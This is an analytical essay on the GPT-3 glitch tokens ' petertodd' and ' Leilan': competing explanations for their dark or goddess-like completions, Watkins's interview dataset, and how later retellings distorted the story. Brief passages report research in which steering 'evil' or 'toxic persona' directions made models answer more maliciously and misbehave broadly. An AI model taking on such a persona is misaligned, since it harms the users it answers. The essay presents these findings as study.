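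It explains these things partly because the commenter chose the ingredients after seeing the completions. The comment does give a reason to expect something like this, since differences between words lie closer to the centre than ordinary words do, and the embeddings of rare tokens may stay near the centre too. But this concerns only a token's distance from the centre, and gives no reason for ' petertodd' to lie in the direction of antagonists rather than some other kind of character.

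The commenter tried two quick tests on davinci-instruct-beta. The model translated ' petertodd' as "enemy" in Czech, "Holocaust denier" in French and "Feynman" in Chinese. Given examples of words written as subtractions, such as "bravery" = "soldier" − "coward", it gave "dictator" − "president", "antagonist" − "protagonist" and "reference" − "word". As the commenter recognized, this doesn't prove anything. The subtractions were generated text that looked like vector arithmetic, not a readout of the model's embeddings.

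A direct test would skip the token and feed the proposed numbers straight into the model. Only OpenAI could have done this with GPT-3, but anyone can do it with an open model. The commenter considered trying it on LLaMA, Meta's open model, but didn't have time.

The same commenter raised a scarier possibility, that the token triggered the model's representation of itself. Kulveit and rosehadshar argue that such self-understanding could develop as models train on more and more text written by models. The commenter doubted that GPT-3 had reached this stage, or that an unused token would naturally trigger such a representation.

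### Hashes and Bitcoin quarrels

If GPT-3 did learn something from the few texts that contained ' petertodd', what it learned depends on what those texts were. One reader pointed out that Peter Todd's GitHub username often appears near cryptographic hashes. A hash is a long string of letters and digits that a program computes from a file or message, and it is practically random to anyone trying to predict it. A language model in training would do very badly on these passages, so perhaps it learned that almost anything could follow ' petertodd'.

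That would explain the unstable answers, and one experiment seems to fit. Given the words "abase ' petertodd'" at temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta counted upwards in hexadecimal, the notation in which people usually write hashes, though the word "abase" may have been enough to suggest a number base. But unpredictability would not by itself explain the hostility. It need not explain the stories about entropy either. Entropy is also the technical term for unpredictability, but a model can have trouble predicting text without writing about the concept. The reader noted that another glitch token, 'SmartyHeaderCode', also tends to precede hashes. If hashes caused the dark tone, that token should share it, but Watkins reports no villain tests for 'SmartyHeaderCode'.

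Todd's online quarrels are a more likely source of the dark tone. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* notes that he drew a lot of online hostility for his views on how Bitcoin should work, and suggests that this pushed the embedding towards an "evil wizard / antagonist" type. Gregory Maxwell had independently described a campaign of harassment against himself and Todd. Such abuse would affect a model in the same way whether or not any of it was fair. Watkins also thought that trolling in general had shaped the character, after davinci's output in one mock interview described ' petertodd' as a troll god of the internet.

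Nobody has shown the hostile texts from GPT-3's training data, though. A reader of Watkins's 2024 post ran an automated search for prompts that would make GPT-2 continue with ' petertodd', and the continuations looked like chat logs in which developers politely discuss proof of work, the computation that secures Bitcoin. One resembled the header of an email from March 2016. The examples contained no abuse, although GPT-2 is a different model and some of the prompts already contained ' gmaxwell'.

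Maxwell's token would be a good test. If harassment on Reddit made ' petertodd' sinister, ' gmaxwell' should have become sinister too. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for something reassuring about ' gmaxwell', he mostly got text about cryptocurrency and technology. But that model's answers were polite about nearly everything, and he doesn't report asking davinci-instruct-beta, whose answers were less polite, the Bible or Tarot questions about ' gmaxwell'.

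### The Shadow and the Great Mother

Watkins's own, more ambitious theory draws on Carl Jung, who held that myths and dreams share a stock of archetypes, figures such as the Shadow, the Trickster and the Great Mother. Watkins proposed that GPT-3 had learned at least two of these from human writing, a mixture of Shadow and Trickster and a Great Mother Goddess, and had encoded each as a direction in its embedding space. He suggested that the tokens ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' happened to lie close to those directions, so either could influence a whole text. The worship of Ishtar near Tell Leilan and quarrels about Bitcoin might have helped push them there. He called the hypothesis "admittedly vague".

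He took the idea of colouring a text from steering vectors. Alex Turner and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding numbers derived from a word such as "wedding" to the internal activity of GPT-2 XL made it bring weddings into unrelated text. The comparison is loose, because Turner's team added their numbers partway through the model's layers, at a strength they could choose, whereas a token's embedding goes in at the bottom and passes through every layer. Still, an unusual embedding might well have a similar effect.

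It is harder to show that the tokens lay near those directions. Watkins had trained simple classifiers on GPT-J's embeddings that could identify a token's first letter with more than 97 per cent accuracy. He found it easy to train others that predicted which Tarot card GPT-4 would associate with a token, and he concluded that there are "directions for everything". If so, it means little that a token points somewhat towards one of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, positive or negative, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. To support the theory, the similarity for ' petertodd' would have to be well above this, and above the figures for most other tokens, but Watkins had no way to measure it for GPT-3.

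His other support is weaker. He had GPT-4 write letters about the findings in Jung's voice, and felt that it had reached his own interpretation almost independently. But he had told it to use Jung's theory of archetypes and to make the letters uncanny.

Better evidence comes from his last weeks of access, when he had GPT-3 answer interview questions as ' Leilan'. Soon after the shutdown he ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into other tokens, and the character "noticeably disintegrated". The token may have mattered, but the model had also changed, and the opening text already described ' Leilan' as an archetype associated with moon goddesses and compassion. Running the same interview with GPT-3 under another name would have been a proper control.

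Later research makes one part of the theory more believable. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published a way to compute "persona vectors". They prompted a model to display a trait and then to avoid it, and took the difference in its average internal activity. Adding the vector for "evil" made the model's answers more malicious. The same year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It was most active on text quoting morally dubious characters, and strengthening it made the model misbehave more broadly.

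Directions for character traits therefore exist, and some of them seem to come from fictional and real villains in the training text. Neither team studied ' petertodd' or GPT-3, and both found these directions in activity inside the model, whereas Watkins wrote about embeddings. Their findings make it possible that ' petertodd' activated something similar, but don't show that it did.

### A ruler and a mother

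Once GPT-3 was no longer available, Watkins tested ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' on two sizes of GPT-2 and on GPT-J. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* describes three prompts, one about what "the archetypes" ' Leilan' and ' petertodd' represent "respectively" and one about each name alone. He ran each prompt 250 times per model at temperature 1, then had three chatbots summarise the results.

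In the summaries, ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' look more like a ruler and a mother than a demon and a goddess. According to Claude Opus, the smallest GPT-2 model portrayed ' petertodd' as a king, priest or patriarch, and ' Leilan' as a mother, wife or healer. GPT-2 XL portrayed ' petertodd' as a stubborn, conservative everyman who was sometimes a villain. GPT-J usually portrayed him as a warrior, leader or scholar, and occasionally as a tyrant.

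These prompts strongly encourage a pair of opposites, and one name sounds male and the other female. The summaries are also unreliable. For the smallest GPT-2, Claude Opus described ' Leilan' as a supportive woman, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet emphasised rulers, kings and priests. GPT-4o treated the same data as mainly about ' Leilan' and imagined her opposite to suggest what ' petertodd' "might" represent.

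A plainer prompt gave darker results. Watkins had each model list twenty English words typically associated with each name, 150 times, and found many more of the negative and disturbing associations he knew from GPT-3, along with some about Bitcoin. These lists are better evidence than the summaries because the prompt doesn't mention archetypes. Since GPT-2 and GPT-J learned from different text, a dark tone in both would be less likely to be an accident and more likely to come from hostile writing about Bitcoin. But Watkins presented the words as word clouds and didn't include a control name, so it's hard to judge how strong the tendency was.

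GPT-J's embeddings suggest otherwise. When Watkins looked up the tokens closest to ' petertodd', he found them "all pretty innocuous". For ' Leilan', after he removed the glitch tokens that are close to everything, the nearest was ' Metatron', another character from Puzzle & Dragons. But a token's neighbours are an imperfect guide to its meaning. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Robinson, Dey and Chiang, tested the assumption that the space around each token is fairly flat and smooth, and found that it often fails. GPT-J also never showed the full range of GPT-3's behaviour, so its embeddings can't settle what happened in GPT-3.

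### What nobody can check now

Before the shutdown, the results of at least one other prompt had changed as well as those of the "madness" prompt. By late December 2023, davinci-instruct-beta repeated the string '?????-?????-' correctly in 97 runs out of 100 and gave its old insult in the other three. A reader suggested that a change in hardware or software might have been responsible, rather than further training, which is possible if the two answers had been almost equally likely.

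The "madness" sentence also had alternatives with similar scores by then. After "world of ma", K scored 0.252, N 0.247, D 0.222 and G 0.196, though these scores are inflated, as in the deflection test. D led to "madness" and N led to "manipulation", which would probably have made the story less popular.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, although Watkins had asked for them in case continued access was impossible. A researcher could use them to measure how far ' petertodd' points towards "antagonist" and away from "protagonist", and compare the result with every other token in the list. As it is, researchers have only the saved completions. They can still count and classify those more carefully, but they can't put a different name into a prompt and see what GPT-3 would have written.

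One reader advised Watkins to move to an open model, whose parameters would not change during the research, and to make his own glitch tokens by adding new entries to its vocabulary and leaving them untrained. This could help distinguish between the explanations, though it wouldn't reveal what happened inside GPT-3. A researcher could add the same new token to several copies of a large open model, leave it untrained in one, train it on hashes in another and on forum quarrels in a third, and then ask each copy for the story of the token and the duck.

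## How the token became a ghost story, a goddess and an argument, 2023 to 2026

People joked about the glitch tokens before they found them frightening. When davinci-instruct-beta answered 'StreamerBot' with an insult, Rumbelow cheerfully told the office that GPT-3 had called Matthew a jerk. After the "madness" sentence, she joked that the "OpenAI Mafia" was stalking them. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' became a minor meme in February 2023, and people imagined shouting it at a robot policeman to escape arrest, or saying it to a customer-support agent to check whether the agent was human.

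Other reactions were less playful. One Mastodon user read the completions in which GPT-3 answered ' Dragonbound' with talk of deities, and wrote that it felt like "communing with a demon". At least one person suggested online that Rumbelow and Watkins had made their results up. *′ petertodd’’s last stand* recounts that this didn't bother Watkins at the time, because anyone could open the Playground and check. The accusation mattered more once the outputs changed. Luckily for him, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had by then demonstrated one of the strangest results in a popular YouTube video. But that result was the rude reply to a string of question marks and hyphens, and didn't involve ' petertodd'.

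### The name and the tarot cards

In early 2023 people often pictured a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The monster stands for the program that predicts tokens, and the mask for the polite character it plays. In a definition that Watkins quotes, the real shoggoth does not speak English and "only knows tokens". When GPT-3 spelled out text with hyphens between the letters, it looked to Watkins as if the shoggoth had somehow learned English, "crude prison English perhaps". A reader objected that some people learn to read whole words rather than letters, and nobody thinks their English is less real. The objection seems right, because GPT-3 also predicted the hyphenated letters as tokens, one after another, so they were no more direct an expression of the underlying program than an ordinary sentence.

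Watkins's long report of April 2023 divided its readers. One doubted that anything would "be the same ever again". Another claimed to know exactly who ' petertodd' was, a "silent oppressor" familiar to anyone who had done a lot of emotional healing. A third, who had also done a lot of emotional healing, did not recognize this figure. Comments similar to the second reader's called the token an antimeme, an idea that resists being spoken or remembered, and compared it to Voldemort, whose name the wizards in *Harry Potter* are afraid to say. One asked if it was really a surprise that the model was "reluctant to speak the name of its ultimate enemy".

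If the concept was essential to any good model of human language, as the antimeme theory held, a model with a different vocabulary should have its own ' petertodd' under some other string. Nobody seems to have found one, which counts against the theory, although few people have looked.

Other readers thought the completions meant about as much as tarot cards. One pointed out that people learn to avoid certain thoughts through reward and punishment, whereas ' petertodd' was merely under-trained. Watkins sympathized more with the awed readers and complained about people who were keen to announce that there was no big mystery.

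In the same comments, one reader shared an early, garbled summary that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Another complained that it described a discussion of AI in society that wasn't in the post. An improved version still dropped the leading space and the quotation marks, which Watkins had used to distinguish the token from people called Peter Todd.

### An alarm that nobody heard

Watkins saved many megabytes of dark completions in the spring of 2023, when people were seriously discussing whether to slow the development of language models. He thought the completions might set off "alarm bells" and add to the pressure for a slowdown. Nine months later, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, he called this naive and said he had "definitively failed", apart from a few comments and tweets from people who were terrified.

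A frightening poem shows that a model can write frightening poems, which by itself is a weak reason to stop building models. The better argument was that OpenAI had offered the public a model with vocabulary entries the company had apparently never checked, and could not have predicted what the model would do with them. That argument didn't depend on ' petertodd' seeming demonic, and the token 'StreamerBot' would have supported it just as well.

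With a few weeks of access left, Watkins decided to collect a similar quantity of text about ' Leilan'. He reasoned that if GPT-3 had inferred a mother-goddess archetype from human writing, later models presumably had too, but they would have no stray token that happened to point to it. A large sample of ' Leilan' text might help researchers find the archetype in those models. He also thought such models might already contain systems of human values that one could point an AI towards, though he did not offer this as a serious plan for making AI safe. One more enthusiastic reader suggested that a model doing poorly on its safety tests might do better by asking what Leilan would do.

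### Two language models record a podcast

The resulting ' Leilan' dataset contains more than 6,000 pages of interviews between language models, far more than Watkins expected ever to read. He had GPT-4 play K, the host of a podcast set in 2026, and later an art therapist and a "utopiographer". For each question, GPT-4 read the transcript so far and wrote what the interviewer would ask next. A program added the question and the label ' Leilan' to the transcript, then sent it all to one of the three GPT-3 models, which wrote the answer.

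When a transcript grew too long, the program cut a piece out of the middle and inserted "[corrupted text]", which suited the story. It always left GPT-3 room for an answer of at least 750 tokens, and added "[inaudible]" if the model ran out of room. The session ended when GPT-4 returned the word "BAIL", which it was instructed to do if the guest stayed repetitive, uncooperative or incoherent for three or more questions, or if the text stopped being an interview. The format also scattered the ' Leilan' token throughout the text GPT-3 read, which Watkins hoped would amplify the token's effect.

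Having GPT-4 ask the questions saved labour, and Watkins thought it would also protect him from the charge that a human interviewer had steered the answers. But the opening text already steered them. It described ' Leilan' to GPT-3 as an entity that had surfaced unexpectedly in an AI model, and said that, according to a popular theory, the model had inferred certain "archetypes" from human culture and the token had become associated with one of them. It also listed themes that researchers had noticed, including "the divine feminine, lunar goddesses, compassion, beauty, grace". K then read out a poem that called Leilan a goddess and invited her to introduce herself.

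The questions could be leading too. Watkins had specified a warm, open-minded podcast host with experience of yoga, meditation and psychedelics. In an excerpt from the utopian version, K asks if practices like mindfulness, yoga or meditation could take centre stage in a future society. text-davinci-003, as ' Leilan', replies that it can certainly envision a future with "practices like mindfulness, yoga, and meditation". K then asks about other species, suggesting "cross-species collaboration", which ' Leilan' also favours.

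The base model's ' Leilan' was harder to interview and often switched without warning into Tibetan, Arabic, Japanese or Tamil script. In the final hours Watkins took over as interviewer and asked who she really was. The answer included the description "a fragment of your culture" and the claim "I am not very big", but only the description was close to a paraphrase of the opening text.

Watkins judged from the passages he had read that the character was coherent enough to support the idea of an inferred archetype. But a capable model should be coherent when it is told at the start of every session which archetype to play. He knew he might be fooling himself, and left open whether he had "fallen prey to pareidolia", the tendency to see faces in clouds. He also called the format "hyperstitional", from hyperstition, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Land for a fiction that becomes real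 because people act on it.

### Bitcoin's inventor, and other Peter Todds

On 8 October 2024 HBO broadcast *Money Electric*, a documentary in which the journalist Cullen Hoback concludes that Peter Todd is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. Todd denied it. Followers of the token noticed the film, although Hoback's conclusion did not rest on anything GPT-3 had written. When a reader mentioned it under the April 2023 post, Watkins replied that it had come "as quite a shock" and linked to a website suggesting that somebody might be hiding Bitcoin's origins.

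There was even a completion to go with it, a story about ' gmaxwell' and ' petertodd' that GPT-3 wrote in July 2023, in which ' petertodd' comes into possession of a computer that once belonged to Satoshi. That detail suits a ghost story, but it is poor evidence of anything. A story about the early days of Bitcoin is quite likely to mention its inventor, and this one treats ' petertodd' and Satoshi as two different people.

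In a note in the April post, Watkins wrote that he did not intend to vilify any real Peter Todd, and acknowledged that the subject might make some of them uncomfortable. One of them, Hamish Peter Todd, commented that he had searched his own past for connections and found a documentary about viruses and many posts about video games. He added that he was not "a terrorist or crime lord". Watkins checked the tokenizer and found that it split the username 'hamishpetertodd' into 'ham', 'ish', 'pet' and 'ertodd', so those posts probably had no influence on ' petertodd'. Another reader found the subject "weird and concerning", and said their best friend was also a Peter Todd, a professor of cognitive science who had published on neural networks.

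Watkins told an interviewer in 2024 that he felt for Todd, the Bitcoin developer, but that "fortunately, he finds this hilarious". This account of Todd's reaction is second-hand, and his good humour wouldn't make the story harmless. Watkins suspected that online abuse of Todd helped to give the token its dark tone. If so, a careless retelling attaches that abuse to Todd's name again, this time as something an AI has supposedly discovered.

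### A coin called LEILAN

In the same month, people rushed into AI memecoins, cryptocurrencies themed on internet jokes and AI. McGrath (2024), in *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy*, attributed a jump in the price of Sol, the Solana blockchain's currency, to these coins, many of which had been created on Solana. DL News put their total value at $1.7 billion and described a fashion for "AI cults", coins with playful religious themes that typically had no AI behind them.

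A LEILAN coin appeared on Solana too. In June 2026 its page on Solflare, a digital wallet, described ' Leilan' as a "transcultural lunar goddess and protector of Earth". The page gave no price because there was so little trading, and warned that the coin was unverified. The coin shows that somebody saw a chance to sell the story, but it is little evidence that anyone believed it.

Some followers were more interested in the ideas. Fernandez, a reader of Watkins's posts, loaded the ' Leilan' data and several texts called "OVS transmissions" into NotebookLM, a Google tool that can turn documents into podcasts with AI voices. The first episode explained who Leilan was, and the second compared the two tokens with *yanantin*, an Andean idea of opposites that complete each other through constant tension. Fernandez, who is Aymara, hoped such experiments might correct the Western bias of most training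 data. Fernandez had also long been attracted to the idea of "creating our own gods", though this was closer to an art project or a thought experiment than to worship.

### How the story changed in the retelling

In January 2025 the story became a religion, at least in the introduction to an article. Prideaux (2025), in *Glitchcraft*, announced a "self-generated religion" that was attracting devotees in the real world. Some three weeks later Baylor University published a summary of the article, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025). The story changed at each step:

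| | Watkins's posts | Prideaux | Religion Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Mainly three GPT-3 models, with different results | ChatGPT in the introduction, GPT-3 in the article | ChatGPT |
| ' petertodd' | A token that the models had trouble repeating | A token with "remarkably consistent" dark themes | A name that one token kept producing |
| The cosmic opposition | Common when a prompt named both tokens | Something that "emerged unprompted" | A "regular feature" of ChatGPT |
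| The archetypes | An "admittedly vague" hypothesis | Mythological entities, in the opinion of "some" | Mythological entities, according to "researchers and devotees" |

The worst mistake is in the second row. In Religion Watch's account, the model produces the name unprompted, which makes the story eerier, but Watkins put ' petertodd' into the prompts himself. ChatGPT did write some odd poems about ' petertodd', but only until February 2023.

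Prideaux is more careful about the experiments and includes the warm poems as well as the bleak ones. But the article describes ' Leilan' as linked to the moon, water, emotions and the subconscious, and ' petertodd' as mundane, conservative and resistant to change. It presents this contrast as a clue to "the AI's understanding of reality itself". The article applies this to GPT-3, but its wording closely follows a passage in *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, where Claude Opus summarises what GPT-2 XL, a smaller and older model, wrote when asked about two "archetypes". The subtitle, "The Tale of Leilan and Peter Todd", also turns the token back into a person.

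The evidence for worship is thin. Religion Watch repeats the claim about devotees without naming or counting any. It also cites Beth Singler of the University of Zurich, who thinks AI spirituality could become popular because people can experience it directly, without a priest, through prompts that anyone can repeat. She adds that such movements may be volatile, since social media and cryptocurrency markets can make them explode overnight. Leilan fits her remark about volatility better than the one about direct experience, because by early 2025, a year after the shutdown, nobody could repeat the original prompts, and anyone who wanted to hear from the goddess depended on Watkins's archive or a different model.

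A new token list got rid of ' petertodd', but some writers took the token as proof that language models have a shadow side that no company can patch. Watkins was more interested in myth. He told Prideaux that people had stirred all their stories together in a cauldron and ended up with a crystal, which reveals something different from every angle. He also suggested that the collective imagination was calling Leilan into being, and asked "But what's a real goddess?" in response to the objection that she was only a language model.

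It's a fair question, but it's different from his January 2024 claim, which was about directions in GPT-3's embedding space. The idea that a goddess becomes real because people talk about her doesn't depend on evidence from embeddings.

### The voice moves to Claude

With GPT-3 gone, another model had to continue the character. *The "de-Opus3-ification" agenda*, a Substack note apparently from October 2025, explains that GPT-3's text was used to prime Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to keep speaking as Leilan. These "Leilan transmissions" are presumably the texts that Fernandez had used. But Claude 3 Opus had a strong style of its own, and added capitals, alliteration, many exclamation marks and a fondness for the merging of organic and synthetic life. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was therefore rewriting the transmissions to recover the goddess's "essential voice", which the note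 describes as grounded, direct and ancient.

The note compares this to archaeological restoration, but the older GPT-3 text doesn't look much like the description. The GPT-3 excerpts in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* include long passages entirely in capitals, and one in which almost every line begins "I am the". Capitals and rhythmic repetition are two of the habits the note attributes to Claude 3 Opus. Deciding which passages contain the real Leilan is at least partly a matter of taste.

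In 2026 Watkins released the material into the public domain as a dataset of 1,638 records, of which 600 are GPT-3 transcripts and 1,038 are responses from Claude models. The documentation suggests using it to train language models, which gives the hyperstition a practical way to come true. In the podcast script, ' Leilan' surfaces in a language model in 2026, and a model trained on these records could probably play her quite well.

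It would also spoil the experiment Watkins had in mind when he began the interviews. He wanted to know whether later models had inferred the same goddess from human culture. If researchers now find her in a new model, they will first have to rule out that it learned about her from the dataset.
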